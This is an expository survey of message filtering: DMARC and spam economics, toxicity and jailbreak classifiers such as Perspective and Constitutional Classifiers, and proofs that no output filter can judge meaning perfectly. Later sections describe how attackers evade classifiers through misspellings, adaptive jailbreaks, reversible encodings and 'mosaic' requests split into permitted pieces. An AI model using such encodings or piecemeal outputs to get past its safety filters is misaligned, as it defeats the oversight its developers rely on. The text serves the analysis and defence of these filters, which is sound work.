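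DMARC connects these checks to the From line. In the current version, set out in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), the receiving server compares the domain in the From line with the domains that passed SPF and DKIM, and the message passes if either one matches. By default the two domains need only belong to the same organisation, so mail.bank.example matches bank.example. The bank also publishes whether it wants receivers to reject messages that fail, treat them as suspicious, or do nothing in particular. Receivers can ignore this preference. Many also send the bank reports on mail that uses its domain.

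| Message | Domain in the From line | Domain that passed SPF or DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank sends a statement | bank.example | bank.example | pass |
| Fraudster forges the bank's address | bank.example | other.example | fail |
| Fraudster registers a similar name | bank-help.example | bank-help.example | pass |
| Fraudster takes over an employee's account | bank.example | bank.example | pass |

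DMARC reliably detects the forged address, and the check is easy to audit because anyone with the message, the connecting machine's address and the DNS records can repeat it. But a pass shows only that the domain authorised the message. Herr and Levine warn that a pass doesn't make a message safe or desirable, and that the standard doesn't address similar-looking domains or the free-text name displayed beside an address. DMARC also doesn't verify the part of the address before the @ sign.

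Legitimate mail can also fail authentication. A mailing list usually replaces the envelope address with its own, so the SPF domain no longer matches the From line. If the list adds a footer, the original signature may no longer verify.

### Requirements for bulk senders

For years, these standards were optional for senders. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%.

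Since February 2024, Google has set extra rules for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, these bulk senders must use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, match the domain in the From line to at least one of the authenticated domains, and offer one-click unsubscribe in marketing mail. MediaPost reported in April 2024 that Google was about to start rejecting some of the mail that broke the rules, and that Yahoo was enforcing an identical policy. But Yahoo has no fixed threshold. Mailgun cites a Yahoo manager's view that any organisation that regularly sends mass mail should consider itself a bulk sender. In Mailgun's survey, 36.9% of senders were not familiar with the new requirements, so some of the mail at risk of rejection was presumably legitimate.

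Google stepped up enforcement in November 2025, with more temporary and permanent rejections. Messages that fail authentication can be rejected or sent to the spam folder, whereas a missing unsubscribe button only makes the sender ineligible for help with delivery problems. In May 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical standards for email, put DMARC on its formal standards track. *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026) lists the changes, which include a separate policy for subdomains that don't exist, such as refunds.bank.example, which a forger might invent. AutoSPF, a vendor, expects Google, Yahoo and Microsoft to tighten their requirements further.

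Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that Google recorded a 65% reduction in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users in 2024, or 265 billion fewer messages. AutoSPF describes this as a comparison with 2023. If the percentage and the count cover the same period, unauthenticated messages fell from about 408 billion to about 143 billion. Google released the figures in October, so they can't cover the whole year.

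They also measure unauthenticated mail rather than spam. An honest newsletter and a spammer both drop out of the count if they set up authentication. Even if all 265 billion messages had been spam, they would have been only about 5% of the unwanted mail that Gmail was blocking in 2023, which Kumaran puts at nearly 15 billion messages a day.

### Spam that passes authentication

A spammer with a new domain can publish the same records as anyone else. Google's figures don't show how many spammers did so, or how many sent their mail from hijacked accounts instead. Spammers made similar substitutions in the links they advertised, switching to new throwaway domains when blocklists added the old ones. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) found that 45 sales operations used 69,002 registered domains between August and October 2010.

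Spammers also commonly hijacked other people's web servers. Of the links the researchers visited, 32% redirected at least once, and about 40% of those led to a type of address that usually indicated a page planted on someone else's server. The researchers counted over 8,000 servers that were probably compromised. Similarly, blocklists of sending machines had pushed spammers to send mail from infected home computers and webmail accounts. Today, spam from a webmail account passes DMARC if the provider authenticates its outgoing mail, and if the account is stolen, the provider may suspend its innocent owner.

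Google therefore also relies on recipients' judgement. It tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%. Authentication lets a mail provider link these reports to a domain. Kitterman expects a domain's reputation to be more accurate than an IP address's, since the address is likely to change more often. A spammer can abandon a domain with a bad reputation, but the next one starts with no reputation, and Google applies its rules to new domains on a faster timetable.

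### From the message to the bank

*Click Trajectories* investigated which part of a spam business was hardest to replace. The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months. Their software visited enough of the advertised domains to cover 98% of those links, grouped pages with similar code, and picked out shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software. They then identified the sales operation, or "affiliate programme", that ran each shop. These programmes handled products and payments, and paid independent spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

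To find the banks, the researchers attempted 120 purchases, using a different prepaid Visa card for each, and the company that issued the cards gave them the payment records. In one example, an infected computer sent an advertisement for Viagra on 27 October. The link led to a domain that had been registered nine days earlier with a Russian company and was hosted on a web server in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, the seller's bank was in Azerbaijan, and the parcel arrived from India ten days later.

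Of the 120 purchases, 76 were authorised, through only 13 banks. Three banks served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. This percentage is weighted by spam volume, so the banks' share of sales may differ. It also assumes that every shop in a programme used the same bank, which was true of the researchers' purchases with two exceptions.

Domain registration was fairly concentrated as well, but much easier to replace:

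| Resource | Largest supplier's share of the spam | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Web hosting | over 10% | thousands of providers, from about $30 a month |
| Domain registration | almost 40% | about 900 accredited companies, often under $1 a domain in bulk |
| Card payments | over 60% | few willing banks, and days or weeks to open an account |

A company that suspended 40% of the domains would therefore have caused only a brief interruption. The interruption would have been much longer if a bank had closed the programmes' accounts, since few banks knowingly accept such customers and most Western buyers pay by Visa or Mastercard. When Levchenko and colleagues placed more orders over the next four months, many programmes had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

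The finding applies to spam that sells things. A fraudster who wants a customer's password doesn't need a merchant account.

### What happened when brand owners complained

Visa tightened its rules on high-risk online sales in June 2011, and brand owners began buying fake products to identify the counterfeiters' accounts. They would then complain to the card network, which would trace the seller's bank and threaten it with fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked 40 programmes for over two years by attempting 676 orders, and obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints. All but a handful of the accounts in these complaints disappeared within 30 days.

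The researchers then checked what happened to the next orders they placed with each programme after an account had gone out of use.

| Next successful order | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| none | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks but hardly raised the share that stopped taking payments altogether. For pharmacies, that share was lower after a complaint (13%, or four accounts) than without one (18%). For sellers of counterfeit software, it rose from 18% to 38%, though the 38% was only six accounts.

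McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One software manufacturer pursued every programme selling counterfeit software, and then every new account those programmes opened. Two programmes survived by dropping that manufacturer's products, although a member of a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all of them had closed. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of that brand, so the two programmes kept their banks and went on counterfeiting other companies' software.

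Pharmacies tried something similar by offering drugs under their generic names. They also tried to screen out test purchases by telephoning new customers or asking for identity documents. They lost genuine sales as a result, and one spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were completed. Some sellers routed payments through unrelated businesses, including a Spanish car-rental agency.

The payments also became harder to recognise. Each card transaction carries a code for the type of business, and *Click Trajectories* had suggested that American card issuers refuse transactions with certain codes from the banks it identified. This looked feasible in 2010, when almost 90% of the pharmacy transactions had the right code. Then Visa named the pharmacy codes in its new rules. By 2012, almost half the pharmacy transactions over eight months had a wrong code, such as the one for cosmetics,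 and in the last two months closer to 70% did. The code is a label that the seller or a payment processor can change, although doing so risks a large fine.

Park's *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (2016) reports success with the same approach against services that flood websites with traffic for a fee. It found that payment interventions could limit the operators' abilities and make accepting payments riskier.

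### The cost of substitution

An attacker's cost of substitution is the least it takes to replace whatever a rule has blocked with something that passes. Levchenko and colleagues add the price of the replacement to the income lost while waiting for it. For payments, one should also add any money that the old bank keeps:

*C* = *r* + *t* × *g* + *f*

Here *r* is the price of the replacement, *t* is the number of days without sales, *g* is the profit per day, and *f* is the money forfeited.

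Suppose a seller makes $1,000 in profit on $5,000 of sales a day. Changing a word takes one minute. Getting a new domain takes ten minutes and costs $3. Getting a new merchant account takes 14 days, and the old bank keeps the 10% of the last 90 days' sales that it had held back in case of disputes. McCoy and colleagues describe holdbacks of this size as common for high-risk sellers. The other figures are illustrative, and the table ignores the bank's set-up fees.

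| Blocked item | Price | Profit lost | Money forfeited | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | $0 | $0.70 | $0 | under $1 |
| Domain | $3 | $7 | $0 | $10 |
| Merchant account | not counted | $14,000 | $45,000 | $59,000 |

A rule's effect also depends on how often it makes the seller pay. If a provider blocked one domain every day, the seller would still make $990 a day. If complaints closed each new merchant account after 30 days, the seller would make $30,000, forfeit $15,000 and then wait two weeks for another account, averaging about $340 a day before set-up fees. The brand owner's test purchase would cost a few tens of dollars.

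How much DMARC hinders an attacker also depends on what the attacker needs. A spammer selling pills can use almost any domain, so DMARC adds little beyond the $10. A fraudster posing as the bank gains far more from bank.example than from an unfamiliar name. Without it, the fraudster needs either a lookalike domain, which some customers will notice, or an account that somebody has to break into.

These costs can also fall. McCoy and colleagues report that in 2012 some sellers who had lost their merchant accounts tried to continue with Bitcoin and failed. A seller whose customers already hold cryptocurrency would have a better chance, because the sale doesn't depend on a merchant account that can be closed.

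## Trained classifiers for toxic and dangerous text

A website that wants to keep out abuse has to judge the words themselves, as does a company that wants to keep weapons instructions out of its chatbot's replies. An abusive comment usually sells nothing, so there is no merchant account to close, and its author may be a registered user who passes every check on senders. A trained classifier can recognise insults or weapons instructions that nobody put on a list. Statistical spam filters could also recognise unlisted spam, until spammers learned which words to add to get past them. Later classifiers have had much more training data, and some take account of word order and context.

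### Perspective and misspelled insults

Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service that scores text for "toxicity". They called a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Panels of ten people rated comments from a collection of millions, and the developers trained a model on the ratings. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems.

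In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) report testing the API on 24 February 2017, soon after its launch, with nine insulting phrases from its demonstration page. The phrases received toxicity scores between 79% and 91%. After small changes to the spelling or punctuation of the abusive words, they scored between 2% and 20%, though any reader would still have understood them. Swapping two letters in "It's stupid and wrong" lowered its score from 89% to 17%. Random misspellings worked less reliably, but a change that worked in one phrase was likely to work in others, so an adversary would not have to search for a new one for every comment.

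Hosseini and colleagues also reversed the insults by adding "not". These harmless versions still scored between 65% and 84%, with "It's not stupid and wrong" at 83%. A website could not have fixed both errors by moving its threshold, because any threshold low enough to catch the misspelled insult at 17% would also have blocked the denial at 83%.

A year later, *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test on the same nine phrases, then tried a different change, which a program could make automatically.

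| Version of the nine phrases | Scores in 2017 | Scores in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79–0.91 | 0.88–0.99 |
| With the 2017 changes | 0.02–0.20 | 0.38–0.94 |
| With the 2018 change | not tested | 0.15–0.37 |

Google had evidently updated the model, because eight of the nine altered phrases now scored above 0.40, the limit below which Perspective called a comment unlikely to be toxic. The new alteration brought all nine below that limit. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), which focuses on negated insults, reports no significant improvement since 2017. Both findings may be right, because the 2018 retest concerned misspellings.

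Gröndahl and colleagues also rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research and tested each against six kinds of automatic change to the text. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged texts that are hateful. Scores range from 0 for a classifier that catches nothing to 1 for a perfect one. On unaltered text, the seven scored between 0.43 and 0.76. Five of them read text as words, and for each of these at least one change reduced the score to 0.01 or less. The other two read text as characters and never fell below 0.47, from a starting score of 0.75. Retraining on altered examples recovered much of the loss, but one kind of change still kept all five word-based classifiers at 0.02 or below.

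The classifiers also did badly on unaltered text from collections they hadn't been trained on. One trained on Wikipedia comments scored 0.86 on other comments from the same collection, but between 0.24 and 0.50 on three collections of tweets. Each score is an average over hateful and ordinary text. The different types of model all did about equally well when the researchers retrained them on the same data, so the choice of training data mattered more than the type of model.

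### False blocks and dialect

A classifier can wrongly treat a word as proof of the meaning it often accompanies, even if it reads whole words and so doesn't match "secret" in "secretary". When Gröndahl and colleagues added a swear word to "You are great" in 2018, its toxicity score from Perspective rose from 0.03 to 0.82. They also tested five classifiers on tweets that human raters had judged offensive but not hateful. Four labelled between 60% and 77% of them as hateful. The fifth passed 89%, but only because its vocabulary lacked more than 40% of the words in a typical tweet and it counted unknown words as evidence of harmless text.

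Some of these mistakes affect particular groups. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers generally marked tweets in African-American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. Such a filter often blocks comments from people it should protect from abuse.

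Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers on Perspective and describe the same bias in it. The cause could be who rated the comments, what instructions they had or which comments they saw, but Jigsaw published too little about the ratings for outsiders to tell. They also describe how the bias could harm language models. Some developers used Perspective to remove toxic text from their models' training data, which would have removed a disproportionate amount of African-American English and left the models worse at understanding it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training collections, though filtering is unlikely to be the only reason.

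### Classifiers trained from written rules

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but prompts known as jailbreaks can get the models to answer anyway. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore added separate classifiers for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained them from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted content written in ordinary language. For example, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

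The rules don't judge any replies themselves. They guide the production of training examples:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests for each category in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes accidental refusals.
3. Software translates and rephrases the examples and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A language model invents further attacks, and the developers add a pool of harmless requests and answers to limit false blocks.
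5. The developers train one classifier on prompts and another on replies.

The second classifier estimates, after each token, how likely it is that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reply. It cannot undo this decision if later tokens turn out to be innocent, so a single high estimate matters more than the average. Training therefore moves gradually from the current estimate to the highest one so far:

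*p* = (1 − *ω*) × current estimate + *ω* × highest estimate so far

The weight *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

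The company had also invited people to attack an earlier prototype of the system. It withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts by 183 active participants, who could earn up to $15,000 by finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field. None got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a programming error, which let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it came close to being sound, in Amer and colleagues' sense, largely because it was far from permissive.

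In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that an automatic grader gave participants feedback on their progress, and that the company would normally have updated the classifiers when it noticed an attack. Both points are fair, though an adversary who can recognise a useful answer also gets some feedback.

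### The 2026 successor

The original system judged prompts and replies separately, and testers found attacks in which neither looked harmful alone. These attacks also made the model's answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly under normal conditions, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter this way therefore gets less reliable information, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that others might reduce accuracy by even less.

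Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads each reply together with the prompt. To save computing time, later versions first run a quicker check on every exchange and send only suspicious ones to the full classifier. In the final version, the first check is a "linear probe", a weighted sum of numbers that the language model has already computed while writing, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

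People attacked all four systems. The researchers counted a high-risk weakness whenever a single attack got a system to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk weaknesses | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
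| Prompt and reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly saves computing, and Anthropic puts the extra computing it needs at roughly 1% of what running the model takes. The evidence on security is thinner, because testers made far fewer attempts on the final system. They made one discovery in 198,000 queries, compared with an expected 1.7 if the system were exactly as weak as the two-stage version without the probe, so the result is little evidence of improvement over that version. If discoveries came independently at a constant rate, even a system as weak as the original design would have a roughly 12% chance of showing one discovery or none.

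The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from the 0.38 percentage points in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the new study's rebuilt version of the original design, refusals fell by about a third.

No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in more than 1,700 hours of attempts, although that result depends on who was testing. The testers who earned bounties didn't find one for the earlier two-stage version either, but experts outside the bounty programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

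### The model and the filter together

Many jailbreak studies test a language model alone, but customers usually deal with a model and its filters. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, Findings of the ACL, 2026) tested the whole pipeline. To succeed, an attack had to get its prompt past a filter, make the model produce a harmful reply, and get that reply past the filter too. The study covered ten published attacks, seven models and six filters. It used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic.

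Without a filter, one of the attacks succeeded 98% of the time against Mistral-7B, a small open model. The first column of figures shows how often the filter, once added, flagged neither the prompt nor the reply. The other two columns come from a separate test that used plain requests without jailbreaks.

| Filter | Attacks not flagged | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
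| OpenAI moderation service | 28% | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 8% | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 55% | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe (prompts only) | 11% | 97% | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3 model as a filter | 1% | 99% | 14% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack could be detected by at least one filter, and that tests of models alone may have overestimated the attackers' success. The table supports the second claim well. The first is less impressive than it sounds because PromptGuard also flagged every harmless request, so almost any attack would count as detected by at least one filter.

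Llama Guard has the best balance, but it wrongly blocks 6% of harmless requests. At that rate, if 1% of requests were harmful, as in the bank example, about six in every seven blocks would be mistakes. The share would probably be lower in ordinary use, because the study deliberately chose harmless requests on sensitive topics. Its examples of false blocks include requests for a history of bomb technology and a poem about the Holocaust.

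### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Xin and colleagues then repeated one attack with an attacker who took the filter into account. They again used Mistral-7B, but with OpenAI's moderation service as the filter.

| Condition | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No filter | 97.6% |
| Filter, attack unchanged | 28.4% |
| Filter, attack adapted to it | 88.3% |

The filter reduced the original attack's success rate by 69 percentage points, but the adapted attack's by only 9. The researchers correctly stress that the adapted attack took more effort, but the average number of rounds rose only from 2.03 to 3.42. In difficulty, this is much closer to a spammer buying another domain than to one finding another bank. But the experiment covers only one attack, one filter and one small model. In Anthropic's final system, a tester found the one known high-risk weakness only after 30 hours.

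The two kinds of test measure different quantities. A fixed test takes *n* attacks that somebody collected in advance and reports the share that get through. An adaptive test asks how likely an adversary with a given budget is to get through at least once, when each attempt can depend on the results of earlier ones. The second figure can be high when the first is low, even if the adversary learns nothing. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

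1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If *q* is 4.4%, the rate for the 2025 classifiers on machine-written prompts, the probability that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 89%. The formula treats attempts as independent, which real attempts aren't. Attacks on a well-guarded question may all fail for the same reason, in which case the formula overestimates the chance of success. If an adversary learns from each refusal, the formula underestimates it.

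A collection of known attacks also becomes easier to block over time, because developers can train on it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows more generally that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences that look robust when researchers test them only against fixed attacks.

### Paraphrase, retraining and the missing boundary

A trained classifier can still be a large improvement on a word list. It can catch a paraphrase or translation that nobody anticipated, and developers can retrain it when a new attack appears. For the 2025 classifiers, they can do this by adding a category to the constitution and generating new examples, instead of having to think of the words to block, as they would with a word list.

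An operator who uses a trained classifier instead of a rule gives up a stated boundary. A rule such as "contains 20417733" settles every case in advance. Anthropic's constitution is also readable, but the classifier learned only from examples of it, so the rule permitting high-school chemistry doesn't guarantee that the classifier will allow a particular chemistry answer. Sharma and colleagues report that false blocks rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. An auditor has to test samples to find where the boundary lies, and the results hold only for the version tested.

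Perspective's scores can change substantially between versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version of the service. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public safety benchmark. The service's maintainers had warned that scores might change without notice.

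Developers could avoid this by publishing numbered versions and keeping the old ones available. But Hartmann and colleagues found no current toxicity classifier that offers both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures and where that measure stops applying. Some newer filters, including Llama Guard, let the operator write the policy in the prompt. This makes the intended boundary easier to read, but operators may change the prompt without recording it, and what the policy means in each case still depends on the model.

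Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will close after 31 December 2026. Unlike SpamAssassin, Perspective has no public archive of old versions. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts, but nobody will be able to score other texts after the closure unless Google releases the models.

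## Proofs that no filter can judge meaning in every case

Retraining improved the classifiers, but testers kept finding misses. Better engineering may remove many of them, but several proofs show that for some rules about meaning, no engineering can remove every miss. How far these proofs apply to a system like the bank's chatbot depends on their assumptions.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, start by defining a filter. Let Σ\* be the set of all finite strings that a model's tokens can form, and let *P* be the strings that the provider considers permissible. A filter is then a function *f*:

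*f*(*x*) = *x* if *x* is in *P*, and *x′* otherwise,

where *x′* is a permissible substitute such as "I am unable to answer". The definition leaves no room for misses or false blocks, so it describes what Amer and colleagues call an exact guard. The proofs concern cases where *P* depends on meaning and not only on form.

### Predicting what a program will do

A provider may want to block harmful programs that language models write. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses a harmless example, a gatekeeper that reads each program and must stop any that would ever open a safe. Suppose a perfect gatekeeper exists, one that always reaches the right verdict in finite time.

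1. Take any program *M* and ask whether it ever finishes.
2. Write a new program that runs *M* with no visible effect and opens the safe if *M* finishes.
3. The new program opens the safe exactly when *M* finishes, so the gatekeeper's verdict on it also answers the question about *M*.
4. No algorithm can answer that question for every program. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on itself and does the opposite, finishing if the answer is "runs forever" and running forever if the answer is "finishes". Either answer would be wrong.

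The perfect gatekeeper therefore can't exist. The question in step 1 is known as the halting problem. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that if a provider permits some behaviours and forbids others, no algorithm can sort every program correctly. Rice's theorem concerns the results a program returns, but a program could do damage without returning anything. Amer and colleagues therefore prove a version about the actions a program performs.

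*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) notes that a finite blocklist cannot stop every dangerous program either, because there are infinitely many. Even a single dangerous program has infinitely many variants, since anyone can add steps that do nothing.

Proving a program unsafe is easier than proving it safe. Seeing a program open the safe proves that it is unsafe, but however long it runs without doing so, it might still open the safe later. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. No exception is known below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved the conjecture.

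When a rule protects a secret, even a violation can be impossible to confirm. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two confidential memos it receives. If the report for one memo stops before the report for the other, an observer can't tell whether the program has finished, which would reveal something about the memo, or is still running slowly.

### Why finite outputs only partly help

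Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, because outputs have a maximum length and computers have limited memory. With a maximum length, the number of possible outputs is finite, so a perfect filter exists in principle as a table with a verdict for each one, although someone would have to fill in every verdict.

Pérez-Acle shows how hard that can be. If programs may run for at most an hour, a gatekeeper can run each one for an hour and see whether it opens the safe. An always-correct gatekeeper can't be much faster on every program, because a program can run the gatekeeper on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. A limit on memory doesn't make the task feasible either. A program with *m* bits of memory has 2^*m* possible states, and in the worst case an always-correct check takes roughly that many steps. At a billion steps a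 second, the worst case for 100 bits would take about 40 trillion years.

These proofs concern worst cases. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that a short test usually gave the right verdict. Amer and colleagues also show that the theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite set of outputs accounts for nearly all of the probability. A filter that passed only the permitted outputs in that set would let nothing forbidden through and would rarely block a permitted output. The proof shows that such a filter exists, but not that anyone can find it.

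A filter can also refuse every program it can't verify. Such a filter lets no harmful programs through, but the theorem implies that it will block some safe ones. That may suit a company that runs a few routine scripts, but it would frustrate a general coding assistant's customers.

The bank's replies are not programs. Amer and colleagues extend their result to messages that lead a reader to do harm, but only for a reader who would carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They stress that the extended result is "not a theorem about persuasion". Rice's theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a filter could recognise every reply that would help a fraudster.

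### Reversible encodings

Glukhov and colleagues have another argument, based on reversible encodings, that covers ordinary text and outputs of limited length. An encoding *g* turns each string into another, and its inverse *g*⁻¹ turns it back. For example, suppose an office assistant must not reveal a surprise party, and two employees have agreed that "the printer is out of paper" means "the party is on Friday". If the assistant sends them the message about the printer, they learn about the party.

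The argument makes three assumptions:

- If a string *x* is forbidden, then *g*(*x*) is also forbidden when the reader knows *g*⁻¹.
- The model can apply any encoding that the user describes.
- The filter reads only the output and has no information about which encodings the reader can reverse.

The proof, slightly simplified, then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some strings within the length limit are permissible and others are forbidden.
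2. Choose a forbidden string *y* and a permissible string *z*. Some encoding *g* turns *y* into *z*, for instance the one that swaps them and leaves all other strings alone.
3. When the model outputs *z*, it may have started from *y* and applied *g*.
4. The reader may know *g*⁻¹ and recover *y*, so by the first assumption *z* is forbidden.
5. But *z* was permissible. The contradiction means that either every string is permissible or none is.

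This is consistent with the claim that a table could give a correct verdict for every output of limited length because, as Amer and colleagues explain, the two results concern different kinds of policy. Their policy is a fixed set of forbidden strings, whereas Glukhov and colleagues' policy depends on what the recipient can decode. The message about the printer is harmless to most of the office but leaks information to two people, so no single table entry would be right for everyone.

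The weakest step is the fourth, which forbids a string because the reader *may* be able to decode it. A real operator can consider how likely that is. Nearly all messages that appear to be about printers have no hidden meaning, so a filter that passes them will rarely be wrong. The proof shows that a filter can't be certain, but its error rate could still be low enough to be useful.

Glukhov and colleagues note that users attempting such an attack typically don't know which outputs the filter permits, and may not know what the model would have answered. These users therefore can't swap one known string for another, and need an encoding that works for any answer. If the encoded output looks scrambled, a filter can block it, but the same rule would also block some harmless puzzles and unusual file formats.

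The model must also encode its answer accurately. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues noted that language models often made arithmetic mistakes, but expected tools that run code to overcome this. The published version of the paper, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), reports that GPT-4 Turbo returned unsafe replies in encoded form and that other models did not recognise them as harmful. The need for accuracy is even less of an obstacle now that many models can write and run code, but it still matters because some of the disguised exchanges that got past Anthropic's classifiers made the model much less accurate.

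A filter that reads the prompt as well as the reply may find the instructions for the encoding. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their theorem does not cover such filters, which include Anthropic's 2026 system. They object that working out what a user's instructions will do is the same problem as working out what a program will do. That is true in general, but if the encoding has to finish within a few seconds, the filter may be able to run it and check the result.

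### Readers who cooperate

Spammers can't make much use of private codes, because their messages have to make sense to strangers who don't know the code and will delete anything puzzling. Graham could therefore hope that a spammer who avoided every suspicious word would have little left to say. Someone who posts an abusive comment has a similar problem, because the target has to recognise the insult. But a user who asks a chatbot for forbidden text wants to read it, and may be willing to spend an hour decoding it.

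The difference depends on who finally uses the output. A fraudster can decode a letter he requested, but the victim must be able to read it, so the victim's mail filter can still check the plain text. A program that receives the output must also be able to reverse the encoding, and a payment system that accepts commands in one fixed format will reject an encoded one. Output filters are therefore more likely to work on output meant for strangers or simple machines than on output meant for the person who requested it.

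### Permitted pieces, forbidden whole

A filter that recognised every encoding could still fail if it checked each output separately. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text *w* as *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where *e*₁ to *e*ₙ are permitted pieces and *S* is the structure that joins them. They call requests for the separate pieces "mosaic prompts".

Suppose a school's assistant may explain history but may not write essays. In three separate conversations, a pupil asks for a paragraph on the French crown's debts, one on the harvest of 1788 and one on the Estates-General. The pupil then joins them into an essay on the causes of the French Revolution. Each paragraph is a legitimate explanation, and no single reply contains an essay. Rules about form have the same weakness. The bank's filter can guarantee that no reply contains 20417733, but two replies could each contain four of its digits.

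The pupil had to know which topics to ask about and how to arrange them, which is a good part of writing an essay. In the extreme case, the pieces are single letters, which any useful assistant may output, but only someone who already has the text knows which letters to request. Glukhov and colleagues accept this and say the practical risk must be judged case by case. The risk should be greatest where the structure is common knowledge and the pieces are hard to produce.

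A provider could check a user's conversations together, but no single filter would receive all the pieces if they came from several accounts or several companies' models.

Glukhov and colleagues then combine assembly with encoding. Suppose a filter permits only two replies, "yes" and "no", and the secret is which of 1,000 employees won a prize draw. Ten answers are enough to identify the winner, because they can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. In principle, a model that followed instructions perfectly could convey any text this way, so only a filter that always returned the same reply would prevent every leak.

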